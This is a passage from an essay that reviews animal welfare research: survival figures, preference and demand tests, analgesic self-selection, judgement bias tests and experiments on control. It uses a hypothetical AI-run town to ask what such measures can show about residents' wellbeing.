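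The broilers are a different case from the monkeys because lameness is a health problem. Growth figures did not reveal the birds' poor health, but a farmer who also scored how they walked would have found it. Very bad lameness eventually affects production figures, but only after the bird has been lame for some time. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* explains that such lameness can reduce growth and raises the chance that a bird will die or that inspectors will condemn its carcass.

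### Do cages save hens' lives?

A conventional battery cage prevents a hen from opening her wings, nesting, perching or bathing in dust. Its defenders' one strong reply has been that fewer caged hens die. *Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability of the Variation in Reported Levels* (Weeks, Lambton and Williams, 2016), which used data on 3,851 flocks, found higher mortality in loose housing than in cages. Free-range flocks, which made up most of the data, lost an average of 10 percent of their hens by 60 to 80 weeks of age, and the worst flock lost 69.3 percent.

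If that difference were built into cage-free farming, people who care about hens would have to choose between freedom and survival. Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso (2021), in *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems*, suspected that the difference came from inexperience. Farmers had spent decades adjusting cages, feed and breeds to one another, but many had only just begun to run *aviaries*, indoor houses where hens move about freely. The researchers collected data on 6,040 commercial flocks and 176 million hens in 16 countries, and adjusted all the mortality figures to 60 weeks of age.

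Mortality had stopped falling in conventional cages, but in aviaries it fell by roughly 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year after 2000. In Norwegian free-range aviaries, for instance, it fell from 10.3 percent in 2003 to 3.3 percent in 2010. When the researchers compared only the five most recent sources for each kind of housing, the averages were all between 3 and 5 percent and did not differ significantly.

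This undermines the claim that cages save lives, at least for indoor housing in Europe and North America, where most of the data came from. It does not prove that the two systems are equally safe. The researchers found no usable data from China, India, Mexico or Brazil, they often didn't know the birds' breed, and workers may overlook dead birds more easily in an aviary than in a cage. They also left out free-range and organic flocks where they could separate them, so their results do not directly contradict the free-range figures from Weeks and colleagues.

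Even if cages did have lower mortality, Schuck-Paim and colleagues argue, this would not show that caged hens were healthier. A sick hen in an aviary has to walk to food and water, and if she can't, she soon dies. In a cage she can reach both without moving, so she lives longer while ill. For example, consider two houses of 1,000 hens, where one hen a week in each house develops a fatal illness. A sick hen dies after one week in the first house and after six weeks in the second. After 40 weeks, 39 hens have died in the first house and only 34 in the second. But on a typical day the first house has one sick hen and the second has six, so there is more suffering in the house with fewer deaths.

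Beak trimming similarly improves survival without treating any of the conditions that make hens peck one another. Pecking sometimes kills hens, and farmers reduce these deaths by cutting off part of the beak, which is painful. Schuck-Paim and colleagues write that "what makes animals suffer is not necessarily what kills them". Among the flocks for which they knew whether hens had whole beaks, 84 percent were mostly trimmed.

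### Longer lives in zoos

Zoos provide food, shelter and medicine, and keep out predators, so one would expect their animals to outlive wild ones. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016) tested this on 59 mammal species in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*. They defined longevity as the age by which 90 percent of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. Longevity was higher in zoos for 84 percent of species, including every carnivore. The gain was large for species with fast, short lives in the wild, where predators often kill them. Species with slow, long lives gained little, and some had shorter lives in zoos, probably because few of their adults die early in the wild.

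The definition leaves out deaths in the first year. The method also required groups in which every animal had died, so for long-lived species the results describe the zoos of several decades ago. Zoos have improved since then, at least for some animals. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* reports that females of four marine species now have life expectancies 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild. Before 1990, life expectancies in zoos and in the wild were broadly similar for every species except the polar bear.

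Tidière and colleagues decline to judge zoos by longer lifespans alone. Carnivores lived longer in zoos than in the wild, yet earlier research had found them especially prone to abnormal behaviour in captivity, such as pacing. Nobody measured both lifespan and behaviour in the same animals here, and an animal that paces is not necessarily miserable all day. But someone looking only at lifespans would have no reason to investigate. The wild is also a low standard for survival, so living longer in a zoo may show little more than that zoos keep predators away from their prey.

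King penguins seem to age faster in zoos even though they live longer there. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (Cristofari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a median survival age of about 20.7 years for males in zoos and 13.5 years in the wild. The researchers also took blood from 64 living males and estimated each bird's biological age from chemical marks on its DNA. By this measure, zoo penguins were 2.6 to 6.5 years older than wild penguins born at the same time, depending on the method. The researchers attribute both results to a well-fed, inactive and sheltered life. Zoos feed and protect frail penguins that would drown, starve or be eaten in the wild.

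These marks are an indirect sign of ageing, and the study did not measure illness or feelings. Still, the penguins resemble the sick caged hens. The more a keeper does for an animal, the less its survival depends on its own condition, and so the less its survival reveals about that condition. A wild bird that reaches 20 must be fairly fit, but a bird under complete care may have lived that long only because its keeper was good.

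### Children in institutions

Some institutions have also fed children properly and given them little else. In 1945 the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared one of these, a foundling home, with a prison nursery where mothers looked after their own babies. Each nurse in the foundling home cared for about eight infants, who spent most of the day alone in their cots. Both places were clean and provided adequate food and medical care. Over the first year, the average developmental score rose slightly in the nursery, from about 102 to 105, and fell in the foundling home from 124 to 72.

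The study behind these famous results was weak. Spitz did not assign the babies at random, and the two groups of mothers came from very different backgrounds. He tested different babies at different ages, so differences between them may explain part of the decline. In a 1955 review, Samuel Pinneau pointed out that much of the decline happened before the babies lost their mothers' care.

Spitz's study is also awkward evidence against survival figures. By the end of their second year, 34 of 91 children in the foundling home had died, some of them in a measles epidemic, while none had died in the nursery. The record of care did not reveal the problem, because food and hygiene were in order, but a death rate that high would have alerted any inspector.

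The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provides much stronger evidence. Around 2001, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues studied 136 children, aged about six months to two and a half years, in Romanian institutions. They chose half by lot and placed them with foster families that the project trained and supported. The others stayed under the authorities' usual care, and the researchers did not interfere if the authorities later found one of them a family. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups are very unlikely to come from the children's backgrounds.

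At four and a half years old, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, against 73 in the other group. Twenty-two percent of the foster children had an anxiety or depressive disorder, compared with 44 percent of the others. By three and a half, about half had formed a secure attachment to a caregiver, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. Foster care changed a child's food, play, language and company all at once, so we can't tell from the trial which of these changes helped. The trial does show that the institutions were harming children and that living with a family could partly undo the harm.

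As with Spitz's foundlings, some of that harm was visible in the children's bodies. They were small for their age when the study began, and the imaginary town would have noticed because it tracks growth. But after about a year in foster care, their average height and weight were close to normal, so a growth chart alone would have suggested that they had recovered. Their average IQ at four and a half was still 28 points below that of local children who had never lived in an institution.

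All this evidence concerns very young children, whose brains need attention from adults to develop. It shows that humans can grow normally after and despite serious deprivation. It is much weaker evidence about adult residents of a well-run town, who would arrive with language, memories and friends.

### What a good survival figure is worth

People have good reason to rely on health measures, which are objective or nearly so. Two farmhands will agree on how many hens are dead, whereas the vets who scored the broilers needed a five-day course and then regular video tests to keep their scores consistent. Health is also necessary for most of what makes a life good, so a keeper who neglected it in favor of contentment would soon lose the contentment as well.

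Survival figures also sometimes reveal bad welfare that keepers have missed. Ros Clubb and colleagues published the best-known example in *Science* in 2008, using records of more than 4,500 elephants. Female African elephants in European zoos had a median lifespan of 16.9 years. In Amboseli National Park in Kenya, the median was 56 years excluding deaths caused by people, and about 36 including them. Asian elephants born in zoos lived 18.9 years, compared with 41.7 for elephants that worked in the Burmese timber industry. Amboseli is a single protected park, which makes the comparison favour wild elephants, and the zoo records went back to 1960, so they included a good deal of outdated keeping. Even so, it is hard to explain why animals with vets and no predators died so young unless something was badly wrong with their lives. The researchers suspected obesity and stress.

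The elephant and monkey cases are compatible because low survival is stronger evidence of a bad life than high survival is of a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all institutions give their residents good lives. Survival is high in 95 percent of the good institutions and in 80 percent of the bad ones, because keeping people alive is fairly easy. An inspector who finds high survival should then raise the probability that an institution is good from 50 percent to only 54 percent, since most bad institutions also have high survival. An inspector who finds low survival should raise the probability that the institution is bad from 50 percent to 80 percent.

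So the town's designers can conclude from their record figures that residents are not starving, that the clinics work, and that nothing is damaging people badly enough to stunt or kill them. The figures don't show whether residents are content, or even whether they are worse off than before the system took over.

The figures will also become less informative as the system gets better at improving them. Weight gain was a better guide to a calf's health before farmers had antibiotics, and deaths were a better guide to conditions in a henhouse before farmers trimmed beaks. Lonely people have more heart attacks, so at present a lonely town should have a slightly higher death rate than a friendly one. If the system finds a drug that prevents those heart attacks, the residents will live longer but be just as lonely, and the designers will have lost one of their few signs of loneliness.

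## How can anyone tell what an animal feels or wants?

An animal can't say that it is lonely, as a resident of the town could, so welfare researchers have to infer what it wants from what it chooses and works for, and how it feels from changes in its behaviour. In the 1960s Brambell asked for better signs of welfare than a calf's glossy coat, and over the next forty years researchers developed four main kinds of test.

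### Letting the animal choose

In a preference test, a researcher gives an animal two or more options, lets it try each, and records which one it picks or where it spends its time. The researcher swaps the positions of the options because some animals favour one side.

Brambell's committee had advised against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages, reasonably assuming that thin wire hurts the feet. In an early test of this kind in 1973, the poultry researchers Barry Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose between floors. The hens preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had favoured, probably because a fine mesh supports the foot at more points.

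Hens that choose a wire floor may not like standing on wire. A choice only ranks the options on offer, and both floors may be bad. The choice also doesn't show how strong the preference is. A hen that spends 60 percent of her time on one floor may barely prefer it, or she may need both floors for different things. People spend more time in bed than at the table, but not because they value sleep above food.

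Choices also depend on what an animal is used to. In the 1970s Marian Stamp Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, offered hens a battery cage or an outdoor run. Hens that already lived outside chose the run at once. Hens from cages tended to choose the cage at first, and came to prefer the run only after they spent some time in it. If Dawkins had stopped after the first trial, she would have concluded that caged hens want cages. Animals also usually choose what attracts them now, which may not be good for them later, as when a dog eats chocolate that can poison it.

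### Raising the price

A consumer demand test measures how much an animal wants something by making the animal work to get it. The researcher makes the work harder in steps, for example by adding weight to a door, and records how often the animal still does it.

The best-known example is *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001). Defenders of fur farms had argued that farmed mink must have adapted to captivity because they were healthy and bred well. British farmers had made much the same argument from their animals' thrift. Critics replied that wild mink swim, hunt and patrol long territories, and that a wire cage prevents all three.

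*The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, a draft of the paper, describes an experiment in which each of 16 mink had an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One held a pool 1.5 metres long with 20 centimetres of water. Five others held a raised platform, a nest of hay, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, and objects such as traffic cones that changed daily. The seventh was empty, to measure how hard the mink would work just for more space. The researchers weighted the doors with 0 to 1.25 kilograms in six steps and kept each weight in place for a week.

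They then calculated four measures of value:

- *total expenditure*, the effort a mink spent on a compartment over the whole experiment
- *reservation price*, the heaviest door it would push to get in
- *price elasticity*, how steeply its visits fell as the door got heavier
- *consumer surplus*, roughly how much more it would have paid than it had to.

Elasticity is the slope of a graph of the logarithm of the number of visits against the logarithm of the weight. If a mink makes half as many visits when the weight doubles, its elasticity is 1. If it makes only 10 percent fewer visits, its elasticity is about 0.15, which suggests it treats the resource more like a necessity.

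The pool came first on all four measures. Milius reports in *Consumer survey* that the mink pushed 17 percent more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay nest, which came second. The researchers also shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 percent when they had no food and by about a third when they had no pool. It did not rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. The mink came from stock held in captivity for over seventy generations.

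The gap between the effort and hormone results for the hay nest is easy to explain, since a mink that lost it still had the nest box in its own cage. Counting visits is a harder problem, because a mink that wants the pool as much as ever can respond to a heavy door by visiting less often and staying longer each time.

The most serious doubt is about where the wish to swim comes from. Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, including Cooper, one of the three researchers behind the 2001 experiment, reviewed the research on mink and water in *To swim or not to swim* (2008). They agree that most mink work hard for a pool and that losing one can cause short-term stress. But most mink also work hard for a running wheel, and some never swim at all. Mink that had never had a pool did not consistently show more repetitive pacing and similar behaviour, which is often a sign of frustration. The reviewers conclude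 that swimming is probably not an inborn need, and that having a pool creates the desire for one.

If they are right, the cortisol results show that taking a pool away from a mink that has used one is bad for it, but not whether a mink that has never had one is worse off. Vinke and colleagues take the idea that an experience can create the desire for it from research on drug addiction. An addict may work very hard for a drug he no longer enjoys, so effort is a better measure of wanting than of pleasure. But an experience may also create a desire because it is good. Someone who has never heard music doesn't long for it, but may still be worse off without it.

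### Offering a painkiller

A third method is to give animals access to a drug that relieves a particular kind of suffering. If animals that seem to be suffering take more of it than healthy ones do, they are probably getting relief from it.

The 2008 survey of British broilers found that more than a quarter walked badly, but a bird can limp for mechanical reasons without being in pain. *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (Danbury et al., 2000) offered lame and sound birds from commercial flocks two feeds, one containing the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds chose significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer they were, the larger the share of drugged feed in their diet. The amount of the drug in their blood rose with the amount they ate, and lame birds walked better on higher doses.

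*Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* reports a related experiment that timed birds over an obstacle course. Birds that weren't lame took about 11 seconds with or without carprofen. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without it and about 18 with it. Since the drug sped up only the lame birds, it can't simply be a stimulant.

The link between lameness and dose makes this some of the best evidence of pain in farm animals. It isn't conclusive, because carprofen also reduces inflammation. A bird with less swollen joints might walk faster, and might come to prefer the drugged feed for that reason, even if the swelling had never hurt.

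Negative results are harder to interpret. *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* (Freire, Glatz and Hinch, 2008) used the painkiller carprofen to look for pain in 80 young hens whose beaks had been trimmed at a day old, and found that self-dosing brought no relief. When an experiment of this kind finds no benefit, the animals may not be in pain, or they may not have connected the medicated feed with relief. The drug may also not work on their kind of pain, just as a tablet that helps a swollen knee may do nothing for nerve pain.

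### Reading mood from an ambiguous signal

An animal may have everything it would choose and still be in a low mood. Judgement bias tests try to detect this. They rely on a finding from psychology that anxious and depressed people tend to expect fewer good things and to interpret ambiguous events unfavourably. Emma Harding, Liz Paul and Mike Mendl at the University of Bristol carried out the first such test on animals, using rats, in 2004. It had four steps:

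1. *Training.* Each rat learned that if it pressed a lever after one tone, it got a food pellet. After a second tone of a different pitch, it had to leave the lever alone to avoid 30 seconds of white noise.
2. *Changing the conditions.* Some rats stayed in stable housing. The others had up to two unpredictable upsets a day, such as a tilted cage, damp bedding or a strange rat.
3. *Probes.* Nine days later, the researchers began to play tones with pitches between the two that the rats knew. These brought neither food nor noise.
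4. *Scoring.* The researchers recorded how often each rat pressed the lever after each tone, and how quickly. A rat that pressed was treating the tone as a sign of food, which researchers call an "optimistic" response. Holding back is "pessimistic".

Rats from the unpredictable housing were slower to press after the food tone and after the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also tended to press less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups did not differ in appetite, general activity or weight change, so weighing the rats would not have distinguished the groups.

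The experiment was very small, and its statistics suggest it used only nine rats. The rats from unpredictable housing also hesitated at the unambiguous food tone, and they showed no sign of expecting the noise more often. In the University of Bristol's *Rats may be pessimistic too*, Mendl called the technique promising but acknowledged that "we cannot know for certain" what emotions other animals experience.

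The typical error with this design is reading too much into an animal's inaction. A rat may leave the lever alone because it expects noise, or because it wasn't listening or wasn't hungry. It may also press only because it has trouble holding back. Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by giving the animal two levers, so that it has to act whichever outcome it expects, but this task takes longer to teach.

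Adriaense, Šlipogor and colleagues tried a compromise in *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias* (2021), letting marmosets touch a device to skip to the next trial. Five of the 13 animals still did not finish the training in time. The rest did not become more optimistic after watching a partner look at pieces of banana. Either the partner's good mood did not spread or the test failed to detect it, and we can't tell which from this result alone.

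*Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* proposes that the results could also be explained without mood. An animal that has learned to respond to one signal and not to another will respond to signals in between at intermediate rates, which form a curve. If a stressful experience shifted this curve, changing which tone a rat responded to most, the rat could seem pessimistic about some tones without expecting anything worse.

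### How well do judgement bias tests work?

Researchers have used these tests in more than 200 animal studies. The evidence supports the tests less strongly than *Environmental complexity positively impacts affective states of broiler chickens* suggests when it calls them the "gold standard" for measuring how animals feel.

Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. Each study compared animals in better and worse conditions, such as enriched and barren cages. Animals in better conditions were on average 0.20 standard deviations more optimistic, a small effect by the usual statistical standards. The difference rose to about 0.6 when the researchers used only the signal with the largest effect in the expected direction from each comparison.

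*Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) combined 557 results from 20 papers in which animals received drugs that change mood in humans. This tests *predictive validity*, or whether the drugs shift judgement bias in the direction their effects on people would suggest. The average effect was 0.24, which was not statistically significant. Drugs that act on the adrenergic system, which is involved in the early stages of a stress response, shifted behaviour in the opposite direction to the one predicted. After seeing the results, the researchers left these drugs out, and the effect rose to 0.40 and became significant.

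One can translate these averages into a chance. Suppose someone picks one animal at random from the group that should feel better and one from the group that should feel worse. If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the first animal will score as more optimistic this often:

| Results included | Average effect | Chance that the first animal is more optimistic |
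|---|---|---|
| Lagisz and colleagues, all signals | 0.20 | 56% |
| Same studies, strongest signal in the expected direction | 0.6 | 66% |
| Neville and colleagues, all drugs and signals | 0.24 (not significant) | 57% |
| Same studies without adrenergic drugs | 0.40 | 61% |

A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. The test can therefore help compare large groups, but it provides very little evidence about whether a particular rat is unhappy.

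One argument for the higher figures is that mood should have little effect when an animal knows exactly what a signal means, so an average that includes the training signals will understate the effect on ambiguous ones. But choosing the strongest signal after seeing the results also picks out chance results, and would produce a positive average even if mood had no effect. The true effect probably lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

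Experiments need more animals to detect smaller effects. By the standard formula, a study that compares two separate groups needs about 390 animals in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and about 44 in each for an effect of 0.6. Only 113 of the 459 results that Lagisz and colleagues collected came from studies that reported *blinding*, meaning that the people running the trials did not know which animals had had which treatment. An experimenter who knows that a dog comes from a bad kennel may start the stopwatch a little differently. However, Lagisz and colleagues did not find a clear difference between the results of blinded and other studies, or signs that journals had published only successful experiments.

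Dogs' moods have been difficult to measure. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies, 28 of which used the same basic task. A dog learns that a bowl on one side of the room contains food and a bowl on the other side is empty. The experimenter then puts a bowl between the two positions and times how quickly the dog goes to it. Many dogs hurry to every bowl, which leaves little room for a good mood to make them faster. They may do this because checking an empty bowl takes almost no effort. In one study of 16 Labradors, spatial learning ability accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their times. Dogs' scores also changed a good deal from one test to the next and agreed only partly with other signs of welfare. Some experiments found clear effects, for example after dogs received the hormone oxytocin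 or played scent games.

The result can also depend on how researchers analyse the times. *Using judgment bias test in pet and shelter dogs (Canis familiaris)* (Burani, Barnard et al., 2020) found that shelter dogs were more pessimistic than pets on the raw times, but not on the more common adjusted score. Of the 91 dogs, 25 never passed the training. If anxious dogs are slower to learn, a test like this will tend to exclude the animals it is meant to identify.

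Humans can report their moods, which allows a check that is impossible in any other species. Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, gave 516 people in the UK an online version of the test. Participants said whether a striped patch tilted left or right. A correct answer earned a nominal £4 for one direction and £1 for the other. Some patches were so close to vertical that people could only guess, and guessing the £4 direction counted as optimistic.

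People with higher scores for anxiety or depression made fewer optimistic guesses, but the effect was tiny. Each extra point on the 21-point anxiety scale was associated with a drop of about 0.3 percentage points, so people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by only about 6 points, less than the average difference of 7 points between men and women. The links with anxiety and depression were significant only when the researchers analysed the two separately, because people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. A standard questionnaire on pessimism did not predict "pessimistic" guesses, which suggests that "pessimistic" is a poor description of what the guessing test measures.

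Most of the participants were not seriously anxious or depressed, and studies that compare patients with healthy people have found larger effects. The questionnaires are also imperfect. But Davidson and colleagues point out that if the link is really this weak in people, it limits what anyone can conclude from the same test in animals. They recommend using the test only alongside other measures.

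### The validation problem

Nobody can check a measure of feeling the way they can check a bathroom scale with a known weight, because there is no independent way to observe the feeling. Researchers who validate a judgement bias test have to assume that, say, a barren cage makes rats unhappy, and then see whether the rats in it score as pessimistic. If they don't, the test may be faulty or the cage may not bother them. Lagisz and colleagues faced this problem in all 71 studies. They usually relied on the original researchers' expectations to sort treatments into better and worse, so their average partly measures how often animals behaved as researchers expected.

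Adriaense and colleagues note that a fast heartbeat can accompany either fear or excitement, so it shows how aroused an animal is but not whether the experience is pleasant. Cortisol is also hard to interpret because it helps release energy for exercise as well as rising under stress. In the mink that lost their pool, it rose most in the animals that became most active, so the rise may partly reflect activity rather than distress.

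The philosopher Heather Browning argues that researchers can still become more confident about what an animal feels by checking whether several measures that work in different ways agree. Measures with different faults are unlikely to all err in the same direction, so the best explanation for their agreement is that they all track the feeling.

An invented example shows how much combining tests can help. Suppose half of all groups are suffering, and each of three tests gives a warning for 70 percent of the suffering groups and 30 percent of the others. A single warning raises the probability of suffering from 50 to 70 percent. Three warnings from independent tests raise it to 93 percent. But if all three tests are responding to one other thing, such as hunger, the second and third warnings add nothing and the probability stays at 70 percent.

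The evidence on lame broilers does fairly well by this standard. Vets saw the birds limping, a painkiller made them move faster, and the lamest birds ate the most of it. The limping doesn't depend on the drug, but the other two findings do. The mink evidence is weaker than it looks, because the mink that pushed the doors and the mink whose cortisol rose had all learned to use a pool. If that experience created their desire for one, it could explain both results.

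Browning's method assumes that an animal has conscious feelings to measure, so agreement between measures can't settle whether it does. Someone who believes that chickens feel nothing could accept every result about lame broilers and say that the birds unconsciously avoid damaging their joints.

### Dawkins's two questions

Dawkins has proposed a way to study welfare without first establishing what animals feel. She asks whether the animals are healthy and whether they have what they want. Researchers can answer the first question with veterinary evidence and the second with preference and demand tests. Dawkins thinks that science cannot yet explain consciousness, though she doesn't deny that animals are conscious. She also thinks that the case for treating animals well shouldn't wait for that explanation or depend on persuading people who doubt that hens feel anything.

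Each question also makes up for a weakness in the other. Battery hens can be productive but still want to nest, and a dog can want chocolate that would make it ill. Even for the rats in unpredictable housing, researchers might not need a test of mood. They could let the rats choose between a stable cage and an unpredictable one, and measure how hard the rats work to stay in the stable one.

Someone who thinks welfare consists of experience will object that this leaves out what matters most. On that view, an unmet desire is bad for a mink because frustration feels bad, and if frustration felt like nothing, there would be little reason to build a pool for it. Dawkins can reply that people who hold this view need the same evidence, since they have no better way to find out how a mink feels. But her approach can miss a low mood that none of the options the animal is offered would lift.

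The answers to the two questions can also conflict. Broilers want to eat, but the British survey suggests that many of them would walk better if they ate less. Dawkins's questions identify this problem but provide no way to weigh hunger against lameness. Answers to the second question also share the problems of the tests they rely on, since what an animal wants depends partly on what it has already experienced.

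In the town, the designers can use the four figures to answer Dawkins's first question quite well, but not her second. They could ask residents what they want, though questionnaires have their own problems. They could hardly find out by watching residents, because a preference test needs options and the system picks everyone's meals, bedtimes and homes. Even a choice between two bedtimes would give the designers some evidence of what residents want, whether or not people also value being able to choose.

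## Does having control over one's life matter in itself?

A choice between two bedtimes could benefit a resident of the town in three ways. She could go to bed when she is tired, which the system may have misjudged. She could enjoy deciding, even if she picked the hour the system would have set. Or having the choice could be good for her even if it changed neither her sleep nor her mood, in which case control would be valuable in itself.

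How an AI steward would have to treat people depends on why control over one's life matters. If control is only a means to getting what one wants, a system that predicted everyone's wants perfectly could make every decision for them without leaving them worse off. If exercising control also feels good, the system would have to leave people some decisions, or at least let them believe they were making some. If control is valuable in itself, people who only believed they had it would still lack something valuable.

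### How researchers define agency

Špinka (2019), in *Animal agency, animal awareness and animal welfare*, defines agency as an animal's engagement with its environment out of its own inner motives. He sorts it into four levels:

- *passive or reactive agency*, in which the animal rests or only responds to events
- *action-driven agency*, in which it pursues something it wants now, such as food or a mate
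- *competence-building agency*, in which it explores, plays or practises, and so gains knowledge and skills for later
- *aspirational agency*, in which it plans towards long-term goals in the light of its own past. Špinka thinks this is central to human life and much less prominent in other animals.

Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, define agency as a capacity for "voluntary, self-generated, and goal-directed behavior". Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, are stricter and say an animal has agency only if it engages with its environment successfully and goes beyond its immediate needs.

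A hungry hen that scratches up a worm shows agency by Špinka's definition and by Littlewood's, but not by Englund and Cronin's, because she is meeting an immediate need. A rat that keeps pressing a disconnected lever also fails Englund and Cronin's test, since its efforts achieve nothing. The town's residents are in much the same position as the rat, because complaining about their bedtimes doesn't change them.

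Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb propose to assess agency by looking for choice, control and challenge. A calf that can suck on either of two dry teats has no real choice, because both lead to the same result. A monkey with a single lever that reliably brings a treat has control without much variety. An animal can also exercise control by doing nothing, as when a dog ignores a toy. A challenge is a goal that takes some skill and attention to reach. The animal gets frustrated if the goal is too hard and has little to engage with if it is trivial. Littlewood and colleagues had both problems in mind in 2026 when they renamed one of their standards of care "Appropriate Choices".

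### Control as a way of getting what one needs

The most obvious benefit of control is that it lets an animal correct its keeper's mistakes. Špinka cites an experiment in which individual laboratory mice differed by at least 5°C in the floor temperature they preferred, so any single setting would be at least 2.5°C wrong for some mouse. *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction* (Browning and Veit, 2025) describes saki monkeys that could play recordings by climbing into a tube. The monkeys often chose sounds that the experimenters had not expected them to like, such as traffic.

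Špinka argues that acting for themselves also helps animals learn, because exploring and playing build skills they can use when their circumstances change. A keeper who looks only at an animal's present comfort will undervalue these skills. But animals can also make choices that harm them, and Browning and Veit accept that keepers sometimes have to restrict choices, for example when an animal would overeat.

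Having control is useful mostly because the keeper doesn't know what each individual wants. A keeper who knew how warm each mouse liked its floor could heat it to suit. So the better an AI gets at predicting what people want, the weaker this reason for leaving decisions to them becomes. The argument that people learn by making decisions holds up better, because people who have never decided anything may be helpless if the system fails.

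### Same shocks, different control

Researchers use a *yoked design* to test whether control does more than improve what an animal gets. One animal, the *master*, can influence an event such as a shock or a food delivery. Its *yoked* partner gets the same event at the same moment, whatever the partner does. If the researchers assign the roles at random and the animals then turn out differently, the number of shocks or food deliveries can't be the reason.

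A famous early version of the experiment didn't assign the animals at random. In 1958 Joseph Brady and his colleagues reported on four pairs of monkeys. One monkey in each pair could postpone shocks to both by pressing a lever, and Brady gave the lever to the monkeys that had pressed most in a preliminary test. Those monkeys got ulcers and their partners didn't. This seemed to show that responsibility is bad for the health, but the monkeys with the lever may have been more prone to ulcers from the start.

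Jay Weiss, a psychologist at Rockefeller University, assigned the roles at random and got the opposite result. In an experiment published in 1971, he used 180 rats in sets of three. He wired the tails of two rats in series so that both received the same shocks, while the third received none. One of the two could avoid or end the shocks for both by turning a wheel. After about two days, the shocked rats without control had more stomach ulceration than those with it, whether or not a signal had warned them of each shock.

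In a further experiment, Weiss made turning the wheel deliver a brief shock, and this time the animals with control had worse ulcers than those without it. He concluded that control protects an animal when it gets clear signs that its efforts have worked. An animal that has to keep trying without such signs may be better off with no control.

In 1984 Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and Suzanne Miller found that rats that could not end their shocks showed about as little fear as rats that got the same shocks and could end them, if a signal marked the end of each shock. A rat that ends a shock learns from its own action that the shock is over, and the signal gave the other rats similar information. So some, and perhaps much, of what looks like a benefit of control comes from knowing when one is safe.

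Other animals show the same pattern as Weiss's rats. Englund and Cronin describe an experiment in which monkeys that could shut off an unpleasant noise with a lever had about as much cortisol in their blood as monkeys that never heard it. Monkeys that heard it without a lever had more. They also cite Martin Seligman and Steven Maier's 1967 study of dogs given inescapable shocks. Many of these dogs later did not try to escape shocks even when they could, which Seligman and Maier called *learned helplessness*. In 2016 they reversed their explanation. They now think that passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged stress, and that an animal learns it has control if it gets the chance.

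These experiments are good evidence that control makes bad events less harmful. They say little about a town where hardly anything bad happens.

### Infant monkeys with levers

In *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) tested the effects of having control over good things. They raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four, starting in the second month of life. Infants in two "master" groups could work devices that delivered food, water and treats. Two "yoked" groups had the same devices, but theirs did nothing. Their food arrived whenever a master worked a device successfully. The fifth group grew up in an ordinary laboratory cage without the devices or the variety of treats.

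The researchers began testing the infants in the second half of their first year. The masters were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked infants were, and they explored an unfamiliar playroom more. When the researchers separated infants from their companions, the masters coped better only if they could actively do something about it. On most measures, the yoked infants did no better than the infants from the ordinary cage.

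This is the closest parallel to the town in the animal research, because the masters and the yoked infants were equally well supplied. The extra treats made little measurable difference to the infants that couldn't control them.

The four monkeys in each group lived together and influenced one another, so it is safer to treat the experiment as a comparison of only two master groups with two yoked groups. If control had no effect, the two boldest of the four groups would still both be master groups one time in six. *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006) describes a later experiment in which 12 infant monkeys received treats under a similar arrangement for 12 weeks. The masters pressed their levers more often than the yoked infants, but their baseline cortisol was no different.

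Yoking also controls for how much the animals get, but not for whether they get it when they want it. A yoked monkey receives the right amount of food, but at moments that suit another monkey. Timing could also explain a result in marmosets. Englund and Cronin report that extra light and heat improved the marmosets' welfare, and that it improved further when they could switch the lamps on themselves. The marmosets may have liked being in control, or they may have benefited from having heat when they were cold.

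### Choosing when nothing depends on it

A better test of whether control feels good is to offer animals a choice that gains them nothing. Englund and Cronin describe an experiment by Bonnie Perdue and colleagues in which monkeys had several computer tasks to complete and could either choose the order or let the computer set it. The monkeys preferred to choose. They still preferred to choose when the computer used an order they had picked before, so they weren't avoiding a worse order. Their preferred order may have changed since then, but that is a small concern compared with the timing of meals. In another study, capuchins performed better when they chose the order of their tasks, even though their living quarters already gave them many choices.

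Other results of this kind have more than one explanation. Browning and Veit cite experiments in which primates and rodents with a light switch pressed it whether the light was on or off. This could mean they like having an effect, or that they like any change at all. In another experiment, capuchins chose between two icons, and whichever one they neglected gradually shrank and disappeared. They occasionally picked the one they liked less, apparently to keep it available. But an animal in a changing world has a practical reason to keep its options open, so this may show only that control is useful.

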